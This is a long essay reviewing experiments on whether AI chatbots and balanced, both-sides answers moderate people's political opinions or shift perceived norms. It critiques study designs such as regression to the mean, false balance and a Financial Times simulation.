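In August 2025 Walter turned to immigration and compared the bot with other ways of persuading people. Participants rated the statement that the United States should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, and he again excluded anyone at the midpoint. One group chatted with GPT-4o, given the same kind of instructions as before. Another chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who could earn a dollar by persuading them. The third read the list of arguments available to the bot and the human persuaders. Walter reports a sample of 838, but the three groups add up to 847.

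All three groups moved toward the midpoint, and the differences between them were not significant. The text produced the largest change, while the change after a chat with a human was small enough to be chance. Walter's summary puts the reduction at about half the size of the one on Ukraine. People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it dealt best with their concerns, but neither predicted whether they changed their minds. The predictors were how much they felt they had learned and how much they trusted the source.

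Neither experiment found a change in behaviour. In the first, participants could write to their member of Congress, but too few did to show a difference between the bots. In the second, participants could share a dollar with someone who held the opposite opinion, and they gave away 20 to 25 cents whichever treatment they had received.

### Extreme answers drift inward by themselves

Walter's immigration experiment had no untreated group, so its results could reflect regression to the mean. When researchers select people for extreme answers, some of those answers are extreme partly by chance, and the same people tend to answer less extremely the next time.

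Suppose a woman's settled view is 5 on the seven-point scale, but depending on the day she answers 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. The study excludes her if she first answers 4, the midpoint, so if she is included, her first answer must be 5 or 6, which is 1.5 points from the midpoint on average. When the survey repeats the question, she can answer 4 again, so her average distance falls to 1 point. She would seem to have moderated by half a point even though her opinion hadn't changed.

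In Walter's data, the 275 people who did the persuading also moved toward the midpoint, with their average distance from it falling from 1.87 to 1.75. This change was not significantly different from that of the people they were trying to persuade. Walter concludes that persuading others moderates the persuader, which is possible, but the same drift would appear without any persuasion.

A comparison group accounts for drift in people's opinions, because its members drift too. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments that each included one, with 1,035 Americans in total. Participants rated aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. The comparison group then chatted about firefighters, while the others talked with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, about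 the issue on which their view was most extreme. The model was instructed to argue against them, either bluntly or while acknowledging their points and, in most cases, asking them questions.

Using each person's most extreme answer makes regression to the mean likely, and its size can be estimated from the published averages. Across all groups, including the one that discussed firefighters, participants ended 0.55 points closer to the midpoint in the first experiment and 0.63 points closer in the second. But the political bots moved people only about 0.27 or 0.28 standard deviations further than the firefighter bot, or roughly 0.3 points. The firefighter group must therefore have moved about 0.4 points toward the midpoint without discussing politics. Without this group for comparison, the study would have reported about twice the true effect.

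The remaining effect is small and depends on pooling the two experiments. In the first, which recruited only Democrats and Republicans, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their positions moved. Hruschka and Appel measured opinions only right after the chat, so their results don't show how long the change lasts.

Their bots also argued against each person's view rather than for the middle. Participants started, on average, about 4 points from the midpoint out of a possible 5, so nearly all their room to move was toward the middle. A bot that contradicted a moderate would presumably push her away from it. Walter's results don't cover moderates either, because he excluded people who chose the midpoint, even though it was the most popular answer. Both sets of experiments therefore show what happens to people with strong views, but many people in a population don't have one.

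### Less certain, or more moderate?

Some chatbots make people doubt their opinions without necessarily changing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a two-wave experiment with 1,968 participants. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken a person's stated views on subjects such as housing, immigration and economic policy, while a comparison group talked about something other than politics. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that GPT-4 could make anyone more confident.

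Confidence and position are separate measurements, and a change in one does not imply a change in the other. A tenant who wants the city to cap rent rises at 2 per cent may begin a conversation 95 per cent sure of this and end it 75 per cent sure, while still wanting 2 per cent, so her contribution to issue polarisation is unchanged. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, the moderating bot affected people's positions and also left them slightly less certain than those who had talked to the validating bot.

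Lower confidence could still affect the Overton window. People who are less sure of themselves may be slower to condemn views they dislike, which would widen the window, but they may also be slower to defend their own unpopular views in public, which would narrow it. Measuring confidence alone cannot show which of these happens.

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can moderate people's views without arguing against them. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments with 5,000 participants, in which an AI system used Socratic dialogue to prompt people to set out the arguments for their positions. In the first experiment, on gun rules based on mental health, people with extreme positions moderated significantly more after the dialogue than after writing reflectively, doing an emotion-regulation exercise with AI, or getting AI help with grammar. Because the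 other groups answered the same questions, regression to the mean cannot easily explain the difference.

The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate. This time some of their behaviour changed as well, as they donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where members of the two parties had initially agreed most, and among people who had initially had little confidence in their position. After a month, only some of the effects remained, and there was little sign of moderation on other issues.

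These results are relevant to reticence because the assistant's role was to draw out the user's reasoning. An analysis of the transcripts suggests that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, though the quality of their arguments did not improve. But most reticent answers don't prompt the user to think about the other side. The fall in endorsements of extreme comments is closer to a narrowing of the Overton window than most findings in this literature, although someone can decline to endorse a comment and still think it is legitimate to say.

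### How much persuasion, and for how long?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion help us judge how big these effects can get. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant to adopt a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100.

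A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points toward the assigned stance, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.60 points. One month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

These estimates measure movement toward a stance the researchers chose in advance, not the effect of an assistant's default answers. That stance could be closer to the centre than a given participant's view or further out, so an effect of 8 points doesn't show whether people became more moderate. A both-sides answer also contains arguments that pull in opposite directions and may largely cancel out. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, with the model arguing one side throughout, whereas someone who asks an assistant about rent control may read only two short paragraphs.

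The experiments suggest how an ordinary answer could have an effect. The reported comparisons imply that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people about 7 points, so conversation was not essential. Persuasion also rose by about 0.3 points with each additional fact-checkable claim. If facts account for much of the persuasion, an answer that gives more facts for one side can influence readers even if the model wasn't told to persuade them. But this is also a reason to expect a good both-sides answer to moderate people's views. A committed supporter of rent control has probably heard the case for it many times, so most of what is new to her will come from the opponents' arguments.

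But more information does not always help. In Walter's immigration experiment, each additional argument in a chat with the bot was associated with about 0.1 points less moderation. This is only a correlation, and stubborn participants may have drawn more arguments out of the bot. Walter thinks the extra arguments contained little that was new. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

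### What ordinary answers do

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came much closer to everyday use. They gave 1,912 Americans short, factually accurate summaries of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote some of these in its default manner, instructed only to act as a historian and teacher, and others with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing.

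Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), with 3 as moderate.

| Summary | Mean opinion | Effect relative to Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
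| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |

The default summaries left average opinion a tenth of a point further from the midpoint than Wikipedia did. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is, because the two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, happen to fall on either side of 3.5. They found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in these groups. The overall effect may be real, but it is small and the evidence for it is not very strong.

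The summaries with a conservative slant brought average opinion closest to the midpoint. Readers of the Wikipedia text already leaned slightly liberal, so a push in the conservative direction made readers look more moderate. Whether an answer moderates its readers therefore depends on where they start, and is a separate question from whether the answer is balanced.

The study is also a limited test of centrist framing. GPT-4o described events and was not asked to weigh a policy. The study had no control group that read nothing, so the figures compare one source with another and do not show how either changed opinion. They are also group averages, which can shift to the left whether individuals' opinions converge or diverge. Karell said that the effects were modest and that better-known events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would probably have produced none (Dolan, 2026, *Relying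 on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). He thought that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but the experiment measured opinions after a single session.

In an earlier experiment, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure policies with GPT-3.5, now an old model. It was instructed to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral American. The neutral version declined to give an opinion on 76 per cent of the questions in the Political Compass Test.

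Even so, both Democrats and Republicans shifted in a liberal direction after talking to the neutral bot about two policies with mostly liberal support: zoning for apartment buildings, and the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against illegal trade in wildlife and plants. The researchers had not expected this shift, and suggest that party loyalty gives people little guidance on issues that party leaders seldom mention. The questions people asked may also have contributed. About 81 per cent of first messages asked what the policy was, and a plain description of a law against wildlife trafficking is already a fair argument for it.

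Part of the shift may come from how the researchers measured it. Before the chat, participants could say they did not know enough to answer, which counted as 0. Afterwards this option was gone, and the scale began at 1. The reported range of possible changes, from −6 to 6, makes sense only if those zeros counted as opinions. If so, a person who went from "don't know" to mild agreement would appear to have moved several points. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The result is still a useful warning that a neutral bot can move people, though it is a poor estimate of how far they move.

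Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested a balanced bot directly. To prepare for an online discussion with another person, 83 participants each talked to a bot that argued both sides, one that always opposed them or one that always supported them. The researchers expected the balanced bot to change opinions little, if at all, and used it as the baseline. The opposing bot made people more likely to change their initial opinions than the other two did. But with fewer than 30 people in a typical group, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences, of around three quarters of a standard deviation, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest shift toward the middle among people who talked to the balanced bot.

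One group in Walter's immigration experiment also read something close to a both-sides answer. He gave them a list of five arguments for immigration and five against, and nobody pressed a conclusion on them. These readers moved toward the midpoint at least as much as the people who talked to the moderating bot. This is the best sign in any of these experiments that balanced text moderates committed people. But regression to the mean could explain some or all of the movement, and the readers reported understanding people on the other side less well than before.

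A more decisive experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found. Researchers would also need to include moderates, give some participants an assistant's ordinary answer to a policy question and others no answer, and record each person's distance from the midpoint as well as the average opinion.

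### Bots that agree with the user

Much of the moderation in these experiments came from bots that disagreed with people. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear, would disagree less. It might also make people more extreme, but the evidence is mixed.

Walter's validating bot spent up to six minutes confirming people's views on Ukraine and supplying facts in their favour, yet only 6.7 per cent of its users ended further from the midpoint, fewer than the 9.1 per cent who ended closer to it. The gap between liberals and conservatives hardly changed, from 1.80 to 1.84 points. Similarly, GPT-4 did not strengthen people's confidence in the two-wave experiment. A lack of room to move further may explain part of both results. Walter's participants already rated their certainty at about 76 out of 100 before the conversation, and someone who starts at 7 on a seven-point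 scale cannot move outward.

The partisan bots that Fisher and colleagues tested had more effect. Compared with people who talked to the neutral bot, Democrats who talked to the liberal bot became more opposed to policies that conservatives tend to favour, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Republicans who talked to the conservative bot became more opposed to the liberal policies. Neither group became significantly more supportive of its own side's policies. In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Compared with the neutral bot, bots that shared a participant's politics changed the allocations in all four areas for both parties.

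These bots agreed with participants and also gave them partisan arguments they might never have heard. Most people had heard plenty about Ukraine by the end of 2024, but very few had a view on covenant marriage. Agreement may therefore move people away from the middle mainly on unfamiliar subjects, where it comes with new reasons, and leave their views on familiar subjects unchanged.

Sycophancy could also work against moderation because people may choose assistants that agree with them. Walter's participants enjoyed the moderating bot less than the validating one, trusted it less and felt it paid less attention to their concerns. Song and colleagues likewise found that constant opposition tended to lower trust in the bot. A company that tuned its assistant to please users would have a reason to remove the disagreement that moderates them, even if agreement itself had no effect on their opinions.

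The blunt bot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments made people's opinions less extreme by about as much as the bot that listened and asked questions. But it left them about half a standard deviation colder toward people on the other side than the listening bot did, so a bot can bring positions closer together while making feelings worse. Participants were also much more willing to talk to the listening bot again, by 1.35 standard deviations, although it too had argued against the view they held most strongly.

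## Experiments on perceived norms: does balance make fringe views acceptable?

Studies that ask people what others think give more direct evidence about the Overton window than experiments that measure people's own opinions, because perceived norms can change while opinions stay the same. Most of these studies concern court rulings, news articles and panels of experts, so applying their findings to AI assistants requires some inference.

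### A ruling that changed perceived norms but not opinions

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling. They asked participants about their own attitudes and how much other Americans supported same-sex marriage. After the ruling, participants' own attitudes had not changed, but they thought more Americans were in favour. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), participants also expected support to keep growing, and the change in perception was still there weeks later. A second data set, with different people before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern.

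The size of the change is less clear than its direction. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the research team's article in Behavioral Scientist, reports that perceived support jumped by twice as much as personal support had risen in the previous 15 years. In polls, personal support rose by roughly 20 percentage points over that period, so perceived support would have had to jump by about 40 points in a few weeks, which is hard to believe.

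Opinions sometimes change along with perceived norms. Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had 1,673 other people read an invented expert opinion that the court was either very likely or very unlikely to rule for same-sex marriage. Those who read that it was likely thought public support was higher, and their own attitudes became more favourable too. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard said that people's opinions are more firmly held than their perceptions of norms because opinions are tied to their other views, such as religious ones.

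The survey could not show whether the ruling itself or the public reaction to it changed people's perceptions, because they had also seen street celebrations and a White House lit in rainbow colours. The court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, helps to separate the two. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, compared answers given after a draft of the decision leaked with answers given after the official ruling. Perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among people interviewed repeatedly and by 2.0 points in separate samples. The perceived norm thus moved against the ruling, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to extensive coverage of the opposition. Personal support for legal abortion did not change significantly among those interviewed repeatedly,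 but rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples.

People therefore seem to have learned more from the public's reaction than from the court's verdict. People read an assistant's answer in private, where they can't see how others react to it. But the answer can still resemble two of the sources of perceived norms that the Association for Psychological Science lists: summary information about a group, such as a poll result, and a signal from an institution. These studies cannot show whether people regard an assistant as an institution that knows public opinion. One of the most widely covered rulings in decades was followed by a shift of about 2 points, which is also a reason to expect a single paragraph about rents to have little effect.

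### What readers infer from two opposing experts

In experiments on false balance, participants read short statements from both sides, a format closer to an assistant's answer. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether such statements mislead people who also know exactly how many experts take each side.

Koehler first asked American participants to estimate the overall scores, out of 100, of ten unnamed films on a review website. Five of the films had largely positive reviews and five had divided the critics. For each film, a table gave the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. One group saw only the table. Another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had chosen them for that reason.

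People who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the acclaimed films and the divisive ones. Across three versions of the study, their average estimates for the acclaimed films were 1.6 to 4.9 points lower than those of people who saw only the table. The standardized effects on how well they told the two kinds of film apart were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, with the largest in the version where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. Koehler suggests that balance may have a stronger effect outside the laboratory, where quotations tend to attract more attention than background figures. The effect could also be stronger when an assistant's answer gives each side a paragraph and mentions the weight of opinion in half a sentence.

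In that last version, participants also rated how much the critics generally agreed. Those who had read opposing excerpts gave ratings about one standard deviation lower. Their lower ratings were partly accurate, since they had just read ten pairs of critics who disagreed.

Koehler's second study was about economic policy. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading American economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel strongly supported two of the four statements and was divided on the other two. For example, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, but 38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read a real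 comment from one economist on each side. On the carbon tax, one economist called the case "as clear as economics gets", while the other argued that a sufficient tax was not feasible worldwide.

Participants rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. On these measures combined, the comments clearly lowered perceived agreement about the two well-supported statements but hardly changed it for the two divisive ones. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the well-supported statements to guide government policy.

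Stating the true split therefore did not fully correct the impression that balance created. The order of the percentages and comments did not affect perceived agreement. But Koehler had no group that read the comments without the percentages, so his experiments cannot show how much the percentages helped. Balance had no statistically significant effect on participants' predictions about 20 further economists, which they could make almost directly from the table. Balance may distort people's sense of how controversial a question is more than it distorts their knowledge of the numbers.

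Koehler offers several explanations for this but did not test them. Readers may fail to allow for how he selected the dissenting expert, even when they know how he did it. Seeing two comments may lead them to divide the experts into two camps and move their estimate toward an even split. Or the conflict itself may make them less certain. If the second explanation is right, showing comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side should reduce the error. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses a similar idea for public debates, in which each position gets weight according to the evidence for it. An assistant could do this by giving the majority view most of the space, but its answer would then look less balanced.

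What people believe about expert opinion also differs from the norm they perceive. Someone may think that economists are divided on a carbon tax and still expect her neighbours to disapprove of anyone who proposes one. Few of Koehler's participants would have had strong feelings about the films and economic questions they judged, so the results may not carry over to issues such as abortion.

### When a statement of the evidence helps

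Later work on climate change is more encouraging. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) had people read contrarian claims, either alone or alongside the consensus view. The claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view accompanied them and regardless of whether the contrarian had any expertise. But the estimates did not fall among people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Rapp and Imundo conclude that such statements could let journalists include fringe voices without making settled questions look controversial.

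This seems to contradict Koehler, but the two results may answer different questions. A statement of the evidence can leave readers better informed than before, even if a contrarian claim weakens its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read nothing think 70 per cent of experts agree, that reading the statement alone raises their estimate to 85, and that reading it with a contrarian claim raises it only to 78. A researcher who compares 78 with 70 will conclude that the statement more than made up for the contrarian claim. One who compares 78 with 85, as Koehler's design does, will conclude that the claim still had an effect.

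The wording of the label also matters. Koehler cites research in which a vague label, such as one describing an expert as part of a minority, did not fully undo the effect of balance. In another study he cites, on the false claim that vaccines cause autism, figures worked better with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. The benefit may also fade. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports an experiment with 2,898 people in its fourth wave. Both time and sceptical opinion pieces weakened the effect of science coverage on people's own beliefs about climate change.

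On established science, some models seem to supply such labels without being asked. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that when users expressed scepticism, none of three language models moved toward false balance, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often. Few political questions have such a consensus. For a proposal such as the seizure of rented buildings, the nearest equivalent is a poll figure, which measures how popular a view is but not whether it is right.

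### How one position changes the standing of others

An answer that lists a fringe view may also affect how people judge the other views it lists. In *Centrist by Comparison* (2017), the political scientist Gabor Simonovits showed in survey experiments that extreme positions make other positions look more moderate. The activists' strategy described at the beginning relies on this effect.

On the rent scale, which runs from 0 for no rules to 10 for seizure, such a contrast effect could arise if readers judge a position by its place in the range they have just seen. A strict cap at 7 is the most extreme option in an answer whose positions run from 2 to 7. If the answer also lists seizure at 10, the cap is only five eighths of the way up the range, and it may seem more acceptable even if every reader rejects seizure.

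Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin studied a different process in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Before the 2016 presidential election, they offered Americans a chance to have money donated to an anti-immigration organization. People were less willing to accept when others might find out. When the researchers told participants that Donald Trump was very likely to win their state, this difference largely disappeared. The news seems to have made people who already held anti-immigration views less afraid to show them, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind.

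The three lines of research lead to different predictions about what happens when an assistant lists a fringe view, omits it, or lists it with an accurate figure for its support.

| Process | Lists the view | Omits the view | Lists it with its true support |
|---|---|---|---|
| False balance | Readers overestimate its support | Estimates stay as they were | The overestimate shrinks but may not disappear |
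| Contrast | The next most extreme position looks more moderate | The most extreme position still listed looks radical | The neighbouring position still looks more moderate |
| News of popularity | Supporters speak up if they infer that many people agree | Supporters who feel alone stay quiet | Supporters speak up if the figure is higher than they expected, and less if it is lower |

A label can therefore make a view seem more or less legitimate, depending on how common people thought it was. If 12 per cent of residents favour seizure but most people assume that 30 per cent do, the true figure should make the view seem more marginal. If they assume that 3 per cent do, the same figure should embolden its supporters. In the second case, the window may widen because people have accurately learned that the view is more common than they thought, so an assistant could still shift the window by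 giving correct figures.

Leaving out a position can also affect which views seem acceptable. Audits suggest that models are more often reticent about positions toward the edges of debate than about ordinary party politics. If the contrast effect holds for their answers, leaving out seizure would make a strict rent cap look like the radical option. The assistant could therefore narrow the window without criticizing either policy. However, these are inferences from experiments with other sources, and a reader who already knows about seizure may make the comparison herself.

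### Chatbots and beliefs about the other party

One large experiment has measured how talking with a chatbot affects people's beliefs about others' views. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in September 2025 to choose an issue and write down their position. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a summary of that position, and how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. They then exchanged up to four messages with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to speak as a supporter of one party and to agree or disagree with the participant.

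A Democrat who opposed tariffs might, for example, talk to a "Republican" chatbot that also opposed them. Compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, an agreeing chatbot from the other party made participants place that party 11.3 points closer to their own position. It also reduced the distance they perceived between the parties by 9.6 points, from an initial average of about 50. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced this distance by 4.6 points, mainly because participants now thought their own party stood further from them.

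A few messages from a simulated partisan changed participants' estimates of what real partisans believe, but participants' own positions did not become measurably more moderate or more extreme.

Only one of these differences remained at least four weeks later, when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey that the researchers presented as unrelated. People who had met a dissenter from their own party still placed that party about 3.9 points further from their own position than the comparison group did, down from 5.4 points just after the conversation. Kim and colleagues treat the immediate effects as upper bounds on lasting change, partly because participants may have been reacting to the conversation they had just had.

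The experiment also lacked a group that had no conversation. An agreeable chatbot from a participant's own party might itself have made the parties seem further apart, which would make the other conditions look more effective than they were.

The chatbots spoke for a party and took a side, unlike an ordinary assistant that gives a both-sides answer. But a both-sides answer can contain similar information, such as that some Republicans oppose tariffs. Readers might give this less weight because no dissenting Republican is speaking to them, or more weight because it sounds like a general fact. Kim and colleagues' results don't show which. Kim and colleagues also measured only what people think the parties believe, which is one part of the perceived norm. A Democrat may learn that many Republicans share her view on tariffs and still expect other Democrats to criticize her for voicing it.

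### Trust in the chatbot and acceptance of the views it lists

Another study used a chatbot that gave fringe and mainstream views equal prominence. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Shreya Dubey and colleagues had people use Infobot, a news chatbot they had built. It offered four headlines supporting climate action and four giving alternative views, including the claim that climate change is a hoax. Participants read short summaries of at least four articles and then rated the chatbot.

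The first experiment compared 84 people with strong general conspiracy beliefs to 93 with weak ones. The believers trusted Infobot more and were keener to use such a chatbot again. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they accepted human-caused warming, so the researchers repeated the experiment with people chosen for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The second experiment had only 58 participants, but the believers again trusted the chatbot more.

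Dubey's team thinks believers trusted Infobot because it put their views on an equal footing with mainstream science. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot show that balance caused the trust, because no group used a one-sided version of the chatbot. Believers might have preferred any chatbot to a newspaper.

Trust in the chatbot is also weak evidence of how people regard the hoax claim. One user may trust Infobot because it lets her inspect a claim she rejects, while another may distrust it and still conclude from the headlines that many people doubt climate change. Dolan does not report that participants were asked how common or respectable they thought the claim was. Dubey nevertheless warned that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimize misinformation.

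Trust in an assistant could increase or reduce that risk. People who trust it may accept its list of views as a fair sample of public debate, which would help any fringe view on the list. But they may also believe the assistant when it adds that nearly all climate scientists disagree with that view. In the first Infobot experiment, believers opened about as many mainstream articles as the other group did, but spent significantly less time on them than on the alternative ones. Many of the people who most needed a correction might therefore have missed one that appeared deep in a mainstream summary.

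### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no experiment that gives people an assistant's both-sides answer and then measures how acceptable they think others would find each view. Some recent studies have used parts of this design. *Tailored to you* (2026) measured acceptability before and after people used chatbots, but the questions were about chatbots themselves. Participants became more willing to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice or friendship from chatbots, or to tell them intimate things. In one of the four experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 1,272 people wrote social media posts about a conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and reported how likely they would be to share them. This usefully measures willingness to speak in public, but the chatbot argued for one side.

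A direct test could build on the three-group comparison proposed earlier, which varies whether the rent answer includes the seizure paragraph and a poll figure. It would also need a fourth group that reads nothing about rents, so that researchers could tell whether including the paragraph makes seizure seem more acceptable or omitting it makes seizure seem less acceptable. A fifth group could read the full answer as a newspaper article, to test whether it matters that the text comes from an assistant.

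Before and after reading, participants would answer separate questions about seizure, a strict cap, a mild cap and the abolition of all rent rules:

- What percentage of people in your town support this policy?
- Would most of them think it acceptable for a candidate to propose it?
- Would you be willing to defend it at a public meeting?
- Do you support it yourself?

The researchers would also survey the town to compare the first two answers with what residents actually believe and accept. The pattern of answers would help to identify the cause. False balance would raise estimates of support for seizure above the true figure. A contrast effect would make the strict cap seem more acceptable, whether or not seizure did too. If the poll figure worked by telling participants how popular a view is, its effect would depend on whether they had first guessed too high or too low, and would be clearest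 in existing supporters' willingness to speak.

Such a study would need about 700 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the labelled and unlabelled answers. This assumes that the seizure paragraph has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the smaller effects in Koehler's film studies, and that the poll figure halves it. Researchers should also repeat the questions a month later and have some participants consult the assistant every week in between. Most of the effects that Kim and colleagues measured after a single conversation had disappeared within a month, but someone who regularly asks an assistant about politics would keep seeing the same set of positions.

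## Simulated users: the Financial Times estimate of a moderating effect

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, estimated in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026) that every chatbot he tested draws its users away from political extremes. He simulated the users with language models. This let him collect chatbots' replies on many subjects in about a week, but he had to assume how much a reply would change a person's mind.

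### How the analysis worked

According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. Burn-Murdoch had used the same data a year earlier to argue that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch chose 61 topics from the survey and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users came with no information about their politics, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans, so he could compare a chatbot's answers with and without information about a user's politics. He then assigned simulated users to chatbots in realistic proportions, using YouGov data on which chatbots Democrats and Republicans prefer.

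Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but moderated conservative hardliners. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek guided conversations toward the centre-left by similar amounts. This pushed most people slightly to the left and moderated those on the far left. Burn-Murdoch found the same pattern after accounting for which party's supporters use which chatbot and for the chatbots' tendency to agree with the user.

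He also looked at conspiracy beliefs, including the claims that elections are rigged and that vaccines cause autism. These beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population, but the chatbots almost never agreed with them. On these subjects the chatbots sided with the evidence instead of taking a centrist position. The comparison covers only who repeats the claims, so it cannot show whether believers who ask a chatbot about vaccines change their minds.

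Burn-Murdoch's headline is tentative, and he describes the moderation as an average, so some individual conversations may have had the opposite effect. But he writes that the results "strongly support" the theory that chatbots reduce polarisation and favour expert opinion, a view he shares with the philosopher Dan Williams.

### From a reply to a change of opinion

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised the analysis in the online magazine UnHerd (2026). He says Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final position as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's reply (20 per cent). These weights are unconfirmed. Hvylya's description of the method does not mention them, and Burn-Murdoch does not appear to have published a response.

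If the account is right, a user who starts at *u* on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right) and gets a chatbot reply at *r* ends at 0.8*u* + 0.2*r*, a fifth of the way from *u* to *r*. A user at 90 who gets a reply at 50 ends at 82. A flattering reply at 85 would still move her to 89.

The second result is odd because the chatbot has told a hardliner that she is almost entirely right, yet the calculation counts this as a small moderation. Only a reply beyond 90 could make her more extreme. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the replies, and the assumed weight changes only its size. With a weight of 5 per cent, the user who gets a reply at 50 would end at 88 instead of 82, but the claim that chatbots moderate hardliners would not change.

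The table applies the rule to three users and some invented replies.

| Starting position | Every reply at 40 (centre-left) | Every reply at 60 (centre-right) | Flattering replies (15, 50 and 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| 90 | 80 | 84 | 89 |

The two middle columns match the pattern Burn-Murdoch reported. The centre-right chatbot moves the moderate to the right and the conservative hardliner towards the centre, while the centre-left one moves the moderate to the left and the other hardliner towards the centre. Under the averaging rule, any chatbot that gives everyone roughly the same non-extreme answer will produce this pattern. In both columns, the gap between the two hardliners falls by the assumed 20 per cent, from 80 points to 64.

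Even a chatbot that chose its positions at random would seem to moderate hardliners. If its replies were spread evenly from 0 to 100, they would average 50, and users who started at 90 would end at 82 on average, just as if every reply had been centrist. But individual users would end anywhere from 72 to 92, so the spread of the replies would distinguish a random chatbot from a centrist one.

The weights may also explain why Burn-Murdoch's charts still show a polarised public after the conversations, instead of a single peak in the middle. With an 80 per cent weight on the starting position, two groups at 20 and 80 that both receive replies at 50 will end at 26 and 74, however bluntly the chatbot disagrees. The blogger who raises the question in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) suspects instead that chatbots are too agreeable to challenge people.

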